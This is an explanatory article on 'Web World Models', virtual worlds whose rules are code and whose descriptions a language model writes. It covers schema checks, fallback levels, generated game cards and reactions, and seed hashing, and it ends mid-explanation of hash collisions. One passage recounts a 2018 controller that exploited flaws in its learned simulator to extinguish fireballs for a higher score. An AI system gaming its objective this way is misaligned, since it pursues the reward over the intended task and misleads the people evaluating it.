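# Web World Models: virtual worlds with rules in code and content from a language model

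## What are Web World Models, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A Web World Model (WWM) is a virtual environment in which ordinary web code defines the rules and facts, and a language model writes the descriptions and stories. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to write more text. Feng, Zhang and four colleagues at Princeton University, the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Pennsylvania proposed the design in *Web World Models*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 29 December 2025.

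One demonstration, the Galaxy Travel Atlas, shows how a visit works. The user opens a web page and sees a map of a fictional galaxy, where code has laid out clickable worlds. The user clicks one, Velis Minor Node. Code alone determines the planet's identifier, sector, physical type and level of risk. The program passes those facts to the language model, which writes a mission briefing with short cards on terrain, sky, signals and hazards, followed by the opening of a story. In the briefing, Velis Minor is a "stormglass" world with crystalline hazards. Clicking Threx Drift Node brings up a scrapyard metropolis in the same layout. If the model is unavailable, the planet still appears, and the page fills its cards from ready-made templates.

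The visitor in this example is a person, but Web World Models are also meant for language agents. A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The agent acts in an environment, such as an online shop or a text adventure, which receives its actions and returns observations. The state of an environment is the set of facts that are true in it at a given moment, such as where the agent stands, what it carries and which doors are locked.

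### The gap between two kinds of world

Feng and colleagues start from the claim that language agents need persistent environments in which they can act, remember and learn. For example, if an agent notes that the key is in the desk, that note is useless if the desk is gone when the agent returns to the room.

Conventional web applications keep their state in a database, so it persists. In an online shop, for example, a book that a customer puts in the basket is still there the next day. Outside programs reach this state through endpoints, which are addresses where developers have defined how the application replies to particular requests. Engineers know how to test, secure and repair such applications. But an agent using one can encounter only what its developers foresaw and wrote.

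In a fully generated world, a neural network produces both what happens and how it looks or reads. When an agent opens a door, the network generates the room behind it, so nobody has to write that room in advance. Feng and colleagues object that such worlds are "difficult to control, hard to debug, and costly to scale", and that they often lack the guarantees a long-running application needs. Debugging is the clearest example. An engineer can look for the faulty line of code when a shop's software charges a customer twice, but there is no such line when a network lets a player walk through a locked door. The usual remedies, such as more training or a different prompt, may not stop the error from happening again.

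The paper proposes the WWM to fill a "missing middle ground" between the two. Developers write code that specifies which kinds of things exist, how they interact and which actions are possible. The language model generates the rest on demand. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a location into a number, should bring back the same content on every visit. The paper's opening figure, reproduced in The Decoder's January 2026 news report *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore*, compares the three kinds of world using ticks and crosses. In words, the comparison is as follows.

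| | Conventional web application | Web World Model | Fully generated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | A database | A language model, working from facts that code supplies | A neural network |
| Amount of content | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | No |

*Web World Models* proposes this framing but does not count the failures of three such worlds on the same task, or offer a scale for comparing how controllable they are.

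"Unlimited" describes the number of places a visitor can open and the amount of text about them. The kinds of things in the world, and what a visitor can do with them, usually remain whatever the developers wrote, so in that respect a WWM can be as limited as the shop. Two of the demonstrations are less restricted, because they let the model propose new game cards or new chemical reactions in a format that the code accepts. The comparison also has no column for procedural generation without a language model, in which an algorithm makes content when a visitor needs it instead of storing it in advance. A game that works this way already combines rules in code with more places than anyone could store, so a WWM mainly adds prose that suits the place.

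Some earlier work had also explored the middle ground. For example, Feng and colleagues cite agents for text adventures that used knowledge graphs, explicit records of who and what is where, to track changes in the game. The newer idea seems to be that everyday web technology, which many programmers already know, can implement the rules of an open-ended world.

*Web World Models* has softened the criticism of generated worlds in its abstract. The original abstract, still on the project page, said such worlds aim for unlimited environments "at the expense of controllability and practical engineering". The current abstract no longer mentions engineering and says only that building a world primarily through generation makes it "harder to maintain a fixed, deterministic global framework". The newer claim is easier to defend, partly because it is nearly true by definition. If no rules exist outside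 the network, there is no fixed framework to consult. The introduction to the current version is harsher and lists debugging and cost among the problems.

### Three meanings of "world model"

The name invites confusion, since researchers already used "world model" for at least two other things.

In the older sense, a world model is the part of an agent that predicts how its environment will change. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the idea its modern form. One neural network learned what a video game looks like, and a second learned how the picture changes over time. A third, much smaller network, the controller, chose the moves. For a scenario from the shooter Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the first two networks, then moved it to the actual game. *World Models* (2018), an earlier account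 of the work, argues that the simulation can replace the game because an agent never observes reality directly and "only sees what the world model lets it see".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, describes how the controller learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. The predictor was wrong about situations far from its training data, and the search for a high score had led the controller to them. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising a "temperature" setting, which made the imagined game more random and its flaws harder to exploit. This helped, but it did not add a rule that fireballs keep burning. The episode is a better argument for keeping rules in code than anything in the comparison of ticks and crosses, although it concerns a small network from 2018.

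A second use came with language models. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a system that lets agents plan ahead on live websites, where trial and error is risky because an agent cannot take back an order or a new account after submitting it. WebDreamer lists candidate actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. A language model then grades the predicted outcome, giving 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several grades for each action, carries out the best action on the real page and repeats the process from the resulting page. In one example, it chooses to click "Electronics", which scores 0.8, over clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into a text box.

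With GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, this foresight raised success rates. WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks on VisualWebArena, which uses websites that researchers host themselves, compared with 17.6% for an agent that only reacted. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. An agent that actually tried different paths, resetting the site to go back, reached 26.2% on VisualWebArena. But it took about 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with WebDreamer's 179, and live shops can't be reset. WebDreamer worked best when it imagined only one step ahead.

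A WWM is the environment itself, running as software, and does neither of these jobs. When an agent tries a door, the code computes the outcome, which doesn't have to match anything outside the WWM. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor could be wrong about fireballs because it was imitating a real game, but the fictional galaxy has no original to imitate. Accuracy matters only when a WWM stands in for something else, as the paper's travel atlas does for the Earth, or when someone hopes that an agent's training in one will carry over to real websites.

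In *Agentic World Modeling*, an April 2026 survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues sort world models by capability and by the kind of laws that govern the world: physical, digital, social or scientific. By capability, predictors foresee one step, simulators can play out a long series of actions within the rules of their domain, and evolvers revise themselves when evidence contradicts them. The survey discusses WWMs among simulators of the digital world, alongside systems in which a language model writes a Python program to serve as the world model. It calls the WWM a "conceptually distinct variant" because in a WWM "the world model is a running software system".

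WWMs fit the survey's definition of a "world model" only loosely. The survey defines a world model as a learned or hybrid operator, and a WWM's rules are not learned at all, so the design can qualify only as a hybrid. The survey also describes conventional physics engines as explicit executors of laws rather than learned simulators, a description that would suit the code half of a WWM rather well. It presents a system named SWE-World as similar in spirit, though SWE-World does the opposite by replacing running software with a trained model that predicts what the software would return.

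Chu and colleagues' classification is not a test result either. Their table of representative systems marks which ones stay coherent over many steps, respond sensibly to changed actions and obey the rules of their domain. WebDreamer gets the first two marks but not the third. The table covers only a selection of systems, so leaving out WWMs doesn't imply a judgment of them. Chu and colleagues praise code-based world models as interpretable and verifiable based on the general properties of code. Confusingly, they also use "web world models", in lower case, for predictors of websites such as WebDreamer.

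### A design with seven demonstrations

Feng and colleagues propose a way to build such worlds based on four principles: keeping the rules separate from the creative writing, making the model answer in a declared format that code can check, deriving each place from its location by a fixed calculation, and keeping the world usable when the model is slow or unavailable.

Seven applications illustrate Web World Models. Besides the galaxy, they include the *Infinite Travel Atlas*, a globe where the user can pick any spot and get a travel guide. *AI Spire* is a card game whose players can wish for a new card in their own words. *AI Alchemy* is a sandbox of falling particles in which the model proposes what happens when two unfamiliar materials meet. *Cosmic Voyager* adds a running commentary to a three-dimensional solar system. *WWMPedia* searches the web and writes an encyclopedia page on request,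 and *Bookshelf* writes fiction page by page.

*Web World Models* describes these applications and shows pictures of them, but reports no measurements. In all seven, the visitor is a person. The closest thing to a language agent acting inside one of the worlds is an optional supervisor in *AI Alchemy*, which watches the sandbox and can send rain when one material takes over. This is thin evidence for a paper that opens with the needs of language agents, and thinner still for its conclusion about a path toward "hallucination-free worlds", in which the model invents nothing false or inconsistent.

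The Decoder found the demonstrations impressive but relatively simple, and noted that the paper does not show what happens when many agents act at once or when the rules have to change on the fly. The report's claim that the language model cannot break any rules, however creative it gets, is true only of rules that the code enforces.

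## How do the code and the language model divide the work?

Feng and colleagues divide the state of a Web World Model into two parts. At step t, the state is

S(t) = (S^φ(t), S^ψ(t))

The physics layer, S^φ, contains the facts that code stores and updates, such as coordinates, inventories and resource limits. Despite the name, it covers any rule, including the rule that visitors can't spend money they don't have. The imagination layer, S^ψ, contains the descriptions, dialogue and general style of a place, which the language model writes.

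Each step follows a fixed order. Code computes the new facts first:

S^φ(t+1) = f_code(S^φ(t), a(t))

Here a(t) is the visitor's action and f_code is the world's program, which always gives the same result for the same facts and the same action. Only then does the language model, π_θ, write the text:

S^ψ(t+1) ∼ π_θ( · | S^φ(t+1))

The symbol ∼ means that the text is a random sample, and what follows the vertical bar is the model's input. So the program passes the new facts to the model but never receives the model's text.

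### A locked door, step by step

Suppose a visitor facing a locked door types "open the door". The code finds that the door is locked and that the visitor's inventory contains no key, so it leaves the facts about the world unchanged. The model receives those facts and might write that the iron door doesn't move. If the visitor had a key, the code would change the door's entry to "open" and the model would describe an open door.

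If the model mistakenly writes that the door swings open onto a garden, the door is still locked in the code, and the code stops the visitor from walking into the garden. In a fully generated world, the same mistake could have become the new state of the world.

This protects the facts, but the text can still mislead the visitor. A person may ignore the contradiction, but a language agent that sees only the text has received a false observation and may plan its next several actions around the garden. One remedy is to display the code's facts next to the prose, for example "Door: locked".

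The formula for the text also leaves out the action and everything the model wrote earlier, both of which a writer would want. In the corridor, the facts are the same before and after the failed attempt, so the model's input doesn't show that anyone tried the door. A developer has to add an entry such as "last action: open door, refused".

The model doesn't see its earlier text, which causes more trouble as a visit goes on. It might describe a guard as an old man with a red beard. When the visitor lights the lamp, the facts change, and the model writes a new description from those facts alone. The guard may now be a young woman, because the facts never included the guard's appearance. Invented objects are a worse problem, because a visitor may try to pull a silver lever that the text mentions but the code doesn't contain.

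*Bookshelf*, the demonstration that writes fiction, divides the work differently. At each page turn, the code sends the model the reader's chosen style tags, a compact record of the story and a short window of recent text. Feng and colleagues conclude that generating long works is "mostly a state management problem", and they advise keeping the record small and typed. Someone has to decide what goes into it. If a character loses an arm on page 3, and neither the record nor the recent text mentions this by page 90, the model can write the character with both arms.

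### What a schema checks

Code can't use the model's answer unless it arrives in a predictable shape. Web World Models use a schema for this, a declared list of fields and permitted types. The paper's example is in TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript that lets programmers declare types:

`interface Planet {biome: string; hazard: string;}`

A planet must have a biome field and a hazard field, both containing text. The model answers in JSON, a standard format of named fields and values. The answer `{"biome": "stormglass", "hazard": "crystal shards"}` passes, but an answer fails if it omits the hazard or gives it as the number 7.

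But an answer with the biome "Tuesday" also passes, because "Tuesday" is text. The developer can exclude it by replacing `string` with a list of permitted biomes. Even then, the check would accept "desert" as the biome of an ocean planet. If the code has already set a fact, it is safer not to ask the model for it.

Feng and colleagues describe the schema as a filter that eliminates "structural hallucinations" and prevents the model from violating the application's logic. A strictly enforced schema could plausibly eliminate structural hallucinations, but the model's output can still violate any logic that code doesn't enforce, either in the schema or in a later check. A TypeScript declaration doesn't enforce anything on the model by itself. The compiler uses the types to check the programmers' code and then removes them, so the running program needs a separate check on whatever the model returns.

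The simplest way to enforce a schema is to put it in the prompt, check the answer, and ask again if the check fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tried this with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing up to three retries. The share of attempts that failed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The most common fault, found in about 60% of the failures, was wrapping the JSON in Markdown code fences. Removing the fences fixed fewer than half of those answers, because the rest also broke another rule, usually a limit on length.

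Each of Verma's runs needed three valid answers in a row, and with retries, 948 of 973 runs got them. Retries take time, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about nine attempts for each completed run instead of three, and a visitor to a virtual world would have to wait for the extra ones.

A stricter method is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the schema. For example, where the schema requires a whole number, the model can't write the word "two".

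Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small open models and 14 tasks. All the answers fit the schema with constrained decoding, compared with 78.6% to 100% without it, depending on the model. It prevented a typical error, giving a price as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required a number.

The constraint did not fix other faults. One task required two commands, a web search and an email. The smallest model issued only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a response with just one command. Another model issued both commands and filled in every field, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which Chavan calls a "hollow rescue".

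### When the model is slow or unavailable

A model may take several seconds to answer, or fail to answer at all. Feng and colleagues therefore propose a "fidelity slider" with three levels:

- **High:** the model writes new content during the visit.
- **Medium:** the program returns content from a cache, a store of results that it generated earlier.
- **Base:** code fills in templates that people wrote in advance.

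The galaxy atlas keeps its cache in files, one entry for each planet's seed. *AI Spire* falls back on stored sample cards, and *Cosmic Voyager* has a set of ready-made descriptions.

The cache only covers places someone has already visited, so the first visitor to a planet during an outage gets the template. This keeps the world usable, but the planet may get a different description once the model is working again, which can make the world less permanent. The program could avoid this by saving the template as the planet's official description, but then the planet would stay dull.

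### AI Spire: from a wish to a playable card

In *AI Spire*, players fight a series of enemies with a deck that grows as they win. After a victory, Google's Gemini Flash model offers three new cards, or the player can make a wish. Feng and colleagues give the example of a fireball that burns the enemy badly and freezes it too. The wish becomes a card in four steps:

1. The program sends the wish to the model, together with instructions and a schema.
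2. The model returns a JSON object with a name, a description for the player to read, and effect codes. The codes come from a fixed vocabulary that the game's engine can execute. For the fireball, they are a large amount of burn, with the number chosen by the model, and a freezing effect.
3. The program checks the object. For example, the cost must be a whole number, and the card must be an attack, a skill or a power.
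4. The card joins the deck. When the player uses it, the engine executes the effect codes.

Relics, which are lasting items, work the same way. One relic's code amounts to "at the start of combat, strength 1", so the engine raises the player's strength by one when a fight starts.

This doesn't strictly fit the formulas, since a card the model wrote is now a fact in the physics layer. But the model can only combine effects that programmers have already built. It can't invent a card that steals the opponent's turn if the engine has no code for stealing turns. Turing Post's *What is a Web World Model?* lists this as a limitation of the design, noting that new mechanics often require code changes.

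A check of fields and types catches some bad cards and lets others through.

| Fault in the card | Does the check catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no name | Yes, if the name is mandatory | – |
| Its type is "trap" | Yes | – |
| Its cost is 1.5 | Yes | – |
| It deals 900 damage at no cost | Only if the schema sets a maximum | A limit that depends on the cost |
| Its text promises freezing, but its codes contain only burn | No | Rules text that code writes from the effect codes |
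| It is fair alone but unbeatable with another card | No | Simulated fights before the card joins the deck |

Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for Gemini's schema-enforcing feature, says that developers can require fields, list the permitted values and set a minimum and maximum for numbers. It also tells them to validate the values in their own code and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Feng and colleagues mention whole-number costs and card types but no maximum damage, and they rely on the model to pick a reasonable number.

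A mismatch between a card's text and its codes may be the more annoying fault, because players plan around what they read. *Deceptive Game Design?* (2025) describes similar trouble with cards that language models wrote for Magic: The Gathering. Some changed what familiar game elements do, and one, "Verdant Titan", was nearly a copy of the real card "Primeval Titan". An experienced designer would notice such problems, but other people could easily miss them. *AI Spire* is safer in one respect, because its engine applies the same burn effect regardless of the card's text. The model can't change what burn does, even if it describes it wrongly.

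*Pharos Night* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for handling unbalanced cards. Players combine magical materials and type a "spell" for the card they want. The model picks the card's conditions and actions from a fixed list, but never writes a number. It rates each effect on a five-level scale, and code looks up the number that the designers assigned to that level, so a card can't deal 900 damage unless a designer entered that number. If a player asks for too much, the card also comes with severe drawbacks.

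Two moderate effects could still be unbeatable when combined. Hsu and colleagues asked 13 players for their impressions but didn't measure balance. The players rated the AI features 4.15 out of 5 for strategic meaning but only 3.41 for their own sense of control, and six complained that unpredictable results reduced that control.

### How often is valid output wrong?

*Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025), which appeared two months before *Web World Models*, comes closest to testing *AI Spire*'s wish. It presents a game in which players describe spells in their own words and a model translates them into JSON. For example, "a controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call" becomes a wind projectile that the player can steer, with a button that teleports the player to it. The program removes stray text around the JSON and fills in default values for missing parameters. If the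 result is still unusable, the spell has no effect.

Drake and Dong tested four models with several kinds of prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced usable spells 96% to 100% of the time, and the other three models 98% to 100%. These rates are for the whole system, including its repairs, and don't measure how good the spells were. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, almost always produced valid spells, but a language model acting as judge rated them significantly below those of the larger models.

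In a second experiment, the researchers started from random spell scripts. One model described each script in ordinary language, and another had to rebuild the script from the description. Technical descriptions preserved the original much better than narrative ones did. This is unfortunate for a wishing game, because players will probably write their wishes in a more narrative style.

Tasks with a single correct answer allow a stricter test. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 restaurant orders to turn into objects that a computer could execute, which is close to what *AI Spire* does with a wish. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced valid objects every time. It got 83.0% of the orders right when the schema was only in the prompt and 81.3% when the system enforced it, a difference that could be chance. Qwen3-30B also produced valid objects every time, but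 got only about 31% of the orders right. When asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, it put avocado in both. It also accepted an order for pineapple on a burger, although the menu had no pineapple. A list of permitted toppings would have stopped the pineapple but not the extra avocado, since avocado was a permitted topping.

Li's scoring is harsh, since leaving out a default size counts as an error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a given schema, is also harsh. It counted "USA" as wrong where the answer key had "United States", and marked a correct list wrong if the order differed. On ordinary text, the median model fit the schema in 97.5% of its answers, while the best model got 83.0% of the individual values right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the model in *AI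 Spire*, scored 98.3% and 82.2% on the same two measures. Given the strict scoring, the true error rate is presumably lower. Singh and colleagues work for a vendor whose own model was in the test, though it didn't come first.

These figures don't measure how many cards in *AI Spire* are faulty. A card has no single correct answer, since many different fireballs would satisfy the same wish. But a card could contain a mistake like the avocado error, such as burning and freezing the wrong target, and a check of fields and types would miss that too. Li recommends also checking each order against the menu and the safety rules, and refusing it or asking a question if something is wrong.

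Enforcing a schema can even introduce errors. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the schema was only in the prompt, but 48.0% when constrained decoding enforced the same schema. All the entries were valid in both cases. One wrong entry listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, and nearly all the other errors were also in the duration.

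This seems to conflict with Chavan's experiment, in which the constraint made small models more accurate. Llama 3.2 3B's content accuracy, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.99. The results probably differ because Chavan's models often had the right value in the wrong format, which the constraint fixes. Ray's model already produced valid entries, so the constraint could only make it less accurate. For larger models, the effect looks minor. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three of them on meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Developers who use a small model to save money could follow Ray's advice to let it work out the answer freely first and then put it in the required format.

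### AI Alchemy: when the model writes the rules

*AI Alchemy* gives the model more power. It is a "falling sand" game, a type of cellular automaton: a grid in which each cell contains a material, and simple rules about neighbouring cells update the whole grid again and again. Water flows, powder piles up and gas spreads. In a conventional game of this type, developers also write a table of reactions, such as water plus fire makes steam. In *AI Alchemy*, the table can grow during play:

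1. Two materials touch, and the code looks in its cache for a rule about that pair.
2. If there is a rule, the code applies it.
3. If there is none, the code asks Gemini Flash, which proposes a product, such as ash, and the parameters that the simulator needs.
4. The proposal has to fit a schema and stay within certain limits. The code then stores it in the cache and uses it from that moment on.

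Feng and colleagues give an example of a possible chain in which life and fire make ash, ash and water make "nutrient mud", and nutrient mud and life make more life. Players can also describe a new material in words, and the model sets its colour, how it decays and how it reacts.

The formulas from the start of the paper don't fit this game. They make the new facts depend only on the old facts and the action, but here a random sample from the language model determines what happens when two materials meet. Counting the reaction table as one of the facts doesn't help, because the model would then be changing the facts. A formula that matched the game would need a separate table of rules, R:

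S^φ(t+1) = f_code(S^φ(t), a(t), R(t))

When a pair of materials has no rule yet, the model supplies one, and the table grows:

R(t+1) = R(t) + r, where r ∼ π_θ( · | the two materials)

Gravity and flow still come from fixed code. The chemistry is partly random, but only once for each pair.

That first answer is binding because the code always checks the cache before calling the model, so once a pair has a rule, the code never calls the model for it again. Suppose the model answers in one session that fire turns life into ash, and in another that fire makes life spread, as some seeds sprout after a forest fire. Both answers fit the schema, and each becomes the fixed rule for its own session.

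Because stored rules are permanent, a player who has learned that ash and water make mud can rely on it and build something with it. But silly rules are permanent too. If the model's first answer for sand and water were gold, combining them would produce gold for the rest of the game. The paper describes no step in which anyone reviews or replaces a stored rule. Turing Post likewise writes that in WWMs generally, an error in the rules can affect the entire world and is hard to undo.

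The fallback levels also offer less protection here. Feng and colleagues argue that a WWM keeps working without its model because code governs the physics. That is true of the galaxy atlas, where the model only adds text, but the simulator has no rule for two materials that first meet during an outage. It could leave them unchanged, but then materials that the model would have made react stay inert, at least until the model returns.

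Drake and Dong's game has a similar sandbox, in which a model writes the behaviour of new materials, a task that proved harder than writing spells. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced usable rules 82% of the time with the plainest prompt, and between 94% and 100% of the time when the prompt included at least one worked example. "Usable" again means only that the game could run the rules. The prompt includes the full rules of every existing material, which may help the model write new rules that make sense alongside them. By contrast, *AI Alchemy* seems to judge each reaction by the types of the two materials involved.

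New rules can also make old ones wrong. In *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025), a model writes new actions for a text adventure whenever a player tries something the game doesn't support. If a player breaks a bucket, the game needs a new attribute, "broken". The existing action for filling a bucket must now check that attribute, or the player will be able to carry water in a broken bucket. So the system may have to revise earlier actions, and even then it can't guarantee that the player can still finish the story.

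*AI Alchemy* avoids much of this because each reaction involves only two materials, and a sandbox has no ending to spoil. Its problem is that nobody will have thought about how all the rules work together, because there are so many pairs. Ten materials can form 45 different pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more.

The chain of life, ash and mud shows how a runaway could happen. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that burning an overgrowth of life leaves ash, which needs only water to become food for more life.

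Feng and colleagues describe two defences. The simulator limits certain quantities, such as the probability that a material decays and the energy it uses. Such limits can slow a runaway but don't necessarily stop it. For example, a material with a 1% chance at each update of converting whatever it touches would still fill the canvas. At 30 updates per second, each neighbour would last a little over three seconds on average.

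The other defence is the optional AI Supervisor. When one material takes over, it can send rain, burn the material or delete it. The rule that caused the overgrowth stays in the cache, though, and can cause another. Rain and fire, unlike deletion, also act through the same table of reactions. If the Supervisor burns an excess of life and it later rains, the ash turns into nutrient mud and the life can return. Feng and colleagues say that these measures keep the sandbox under control, but they don't report how often it gets out of control with the Supervisor on or off.

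A more direct fix would let the Supervisor or the player delete a bad rule from the cache, so that the model has to generate another. But then a rule of the world could change after players had learned to depend on it.

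## How can a hash function keep an endless world the same on every visit?

An endless galaxy has too many planets to store a description of each, so Feng and colleagues propose recalculating a planet whenever a visitor arrives. Code hashes the planet's coordinates into a seed, which fixes the random choices that fill in the planet. The same coordinates always produce the same seed, so a returning visitor finds the same planet. Feng and colleagues call this "Object Permanence with no storage cost", borrowing the psychologists' term for an infant's understanding that a hidden object still exists.

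### From a location to a seed

For the same coordinates, a hash function always returns the same number. Even a slight change to them should give a very different one.

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The generator calculates each number from the one before, so its output isn't truly random. A program that starts the generator with the seed 12345 will get the same sequence today and next year.

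A random number generator alone can't keep a large world consistent. In *A primer on repeatable random numbers*, Johansen (2015) gives the example of a game with three sections, A, B and C, each of which takes 100 random numbers to build. The game deletes each section when the player leaves it, to free up memory. If the player goes from C back to B, the game needs the 101st to 200th numbers again, but the generator has already reached the 300th and can only move forward. A hash function can be used in any order, so the game can calculate B's seed from B's coordinates wherever the player has been. Johansen recommends hashing the coordinates to get a seed, then starting a generator with that seed and drawing as many numbers as the place needs.

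A toy example, invented here as an illustration, shows the arithmetic. Its hash function is

h(x, y) = (73x + 179y + 41) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after dividing by 1000. The code then reads two facts from the result:

biome = h mod 5

hazard = floor(h / 5) mod 4

Here "floor" means rounding down. Two neighbouring locations come out as follows.

| Location | Sum before taking the remainder | h | Biome | Hazard |
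|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 7) | 2170 | 170 | 0 | 2 |
| (13, 7) | 2243 | 243 | 3 | 0 |

If biome 0 is desert and hazard 2 is storms, then (12, 7) is a stormy desert on every visit. One step east, the biome and hazard are both different, because that step adds 73 to the sum and nearby numbers can have very different remainders.

This toy function is too simple for a real game. Because every step east adds the same amount, the biomes run 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 and then start again, and the combination of biome and hazard repeats every 20 steps. Johansen found a similar weakness in the standard random number generator of the programming language C#. When it started from the seeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, the first numbers it produced were closely related. A game that used them as tree coordinates would place all the trees in a straight line. Good hash functions mix their inputs more thoroughly. Among those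 Johansen compared, MD5 and xxHash looked about equally random, but xxHash was around 50 times faster.

The same weakness affected players of Slay the Spire 2, a card game released in early access in March 2026. The game has separate generators for things such as shuffling, rewards and events. The code seeded each generator by adding a fixed amount for that generator to one number used for the whole run. tck.mn's *Correlated randomness in Slay the Spire 2* (2026) explains that this made the generators' first numbers differ by nearly predictable amounts, so one random event revealed information about others. As a result, players could not obtain the card Rebound in single-player games, and the first fight had a 76% chance of yielding a potion in one opening area but only 4% in the other.

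Players had also complained that an item called Neow's Bones kept giving them the curse Debt. GosuGamers' *Slay the Spire 2 overhauls RNG after players uncover unexpected run correlations* quotes the developer's patch notes, in which an engineer conceded that "everyone complaining about receiving Debt too often from Neow's Bones was right". A Web World Model that seeded terrain and hazards this way might never put a storm on an ocean planet, and its developers might not notice for a long time.

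### How games have used seeds

The space game Elite came out on 20 September 1984. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Universe in 2048 planetary systems*, it had only 32 kilobytes of memory available, yet it offered eight galaxies of 256 planets each. All 2,048 star systems come from three starting numbers, each between 0 and 65,535.

*How the system seeds are twisted to produce entire galaxies of stars* explains the method. The program "twists" the three numbers by dropping the first and appending the sum of all three, so 4, 7 and 13 become 7, 13 and 24. If a sum exceeds 65,535, it wraps around. Four twists produce the numbers for the next star system, and the program reads the system's name and other data from them. Some of these data also affect how a planet looks. According to Fairbank and Moxon, who reverse-engineered the game's rotating planets, one binary digit of a system's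 technology level determines whether its planet has a crater or lines like a meridian and an equator.

Elite generates its systems in sequence instead of hashing each location, so the program must perform 800 twists to get from the first system in a galaxy to the 201st. This is manageable with 256 systems but would be impractical with quintillions.

Each Minecraft world has one seed, and the game creates new land as the player approaches. Seeds have 64 bits (binary digits), which allows about 18.4 quintillion worlds, as Zucconi explains in *The World Generation of Minecraft*. In each world, players can roam an area of 60,000,000 by 60,000,000 blocks, about seven times the surface of the Earth.

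No Man's Sky, a space exploration game from 2016, has a seed for each planet. In *No Man's Sky*, an account of the game, its creator Murray says that this number determines everything on the planet, down to each blade of grass. These seeds also have 64 bits, and discovering every planet at a rate of one per second would take 585 billion years. PlayStation Blog's *41 amazing things you might not know about No Man's Sky* (2015) describes the same kind of permanence that Feng and colleagues want. The console generates a planet when the player arrives, deletes it when the player leaves, and generates it again "exactly as it was" if the player returns.

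Neighbouring planets can be unrelated because there is empty space between them, but unrelated heights on land would put mountain peaks next to ocean trenches. For terrain, games use noise functions, which give nearby points similar values. In the simplest kind, code hashes only the points of a coarse grid, say one every 100 metres, to get their heights. It then blends those heights to fill in the land between. If two neighbouring grid points are 200 and 600 metres high, a spot a quarter of the way from the first to the second is about 300 metres high. The landscape is smooth, and it is the same on every visit because the grid heights come from a hash.

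Minecraft uses a more refined method called Perlin noise. Zucconi describes how the game adds several noise maps together, each with twice the resolution and half the effect of the one before, so that large hills also have small bumps. Early versions used maps of temperature and rainfall to choose the biome. Hot, dry land became desert and cold, dry land became tundra. Both maps changed gradually, so the landscape did too.

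None of these worlds is endless, because a seed of fixed length has a finite number of values. Nobody will reach that limit with 64 bits, but other limits can come much sooner. In early versions of Minecraft, the terrain stopped generating properly about 12 million blocks from the starting point, in a region called the Far Lands. Johansen warns that noise functions generally become less precise far from the origin, so a developer who promises an endless world should test it at very large coordinates.

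### The Galaxy Travel Atlas

Feng and colleagues' Galaxy Travel Atlas uses the same methods to build its map. Noise functions in the file `universe.ts` determine each galaxy's layout, the star lanes that connect its planets, and where resources are found.

The visitor can set the density of planets with a slider. If the code numbered planets in the order it generated them, adding one could turn planet 14 into planet 15 and give it different facts. Feng and colleagues say that the planets' identifiers persist when the visitor moves the slider, but they don't explain how. One solution would be to hash every possible position to a number from 0 to 999 and display a planet only where the number is below the slider's setting. Moving the slider from 300 to 500 would then add planets without changing the existing ones.

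The visitor can also "reseed" the atlas to move to another galaxy with a new layout. Feng and colleagues say this makes the number of reachable galaxies "effectively unbounded". Each galaxy can have its own planet at (12, 7), so the hash function needs the galaxy's seed as well as the coordinates to identify a planet.

The text comes afterwards, when the visitor selects a planet, and the panel displays "syncing" until the briefing is ready. Yaka Outpost is an ocean world, Arda Spire a colony at a ringed gas giant, and Halion Reach Node a dense city. Another panel, the "voyager thread", links several worlds into a longer route. The program that produces the briefings is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between requests, so a briefing can mention what the visitor did on the previous planet only if another part of the program supplies that information.

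The atlas caches the text of its briefings, so The Decoder's report that the researchers "skip storage entirely" is true of the map but not of the text. The cache keeps each briefing the same on later visits, even if the model would write it differently from the same seed.

### When two places share a seed

A hash function can give two places the same seed, which programmers call a collision. In the toy example, the location (58, 5) has the sum 5170, so its seed is 170. That is the same seed as (12, 7), so (58, 5) is also a stormy desert.

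A seed of 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, which sounds like plenty. But among only 77,000 places, the odds are about even that at least two share a seed. This is because any two places can collide, and 77,000 places form almost 3 billion pairs. If the hash function spreads its results evenly, the chance of at least one collision is approximately

P ≈ 1 − e^(−n² / 2N)

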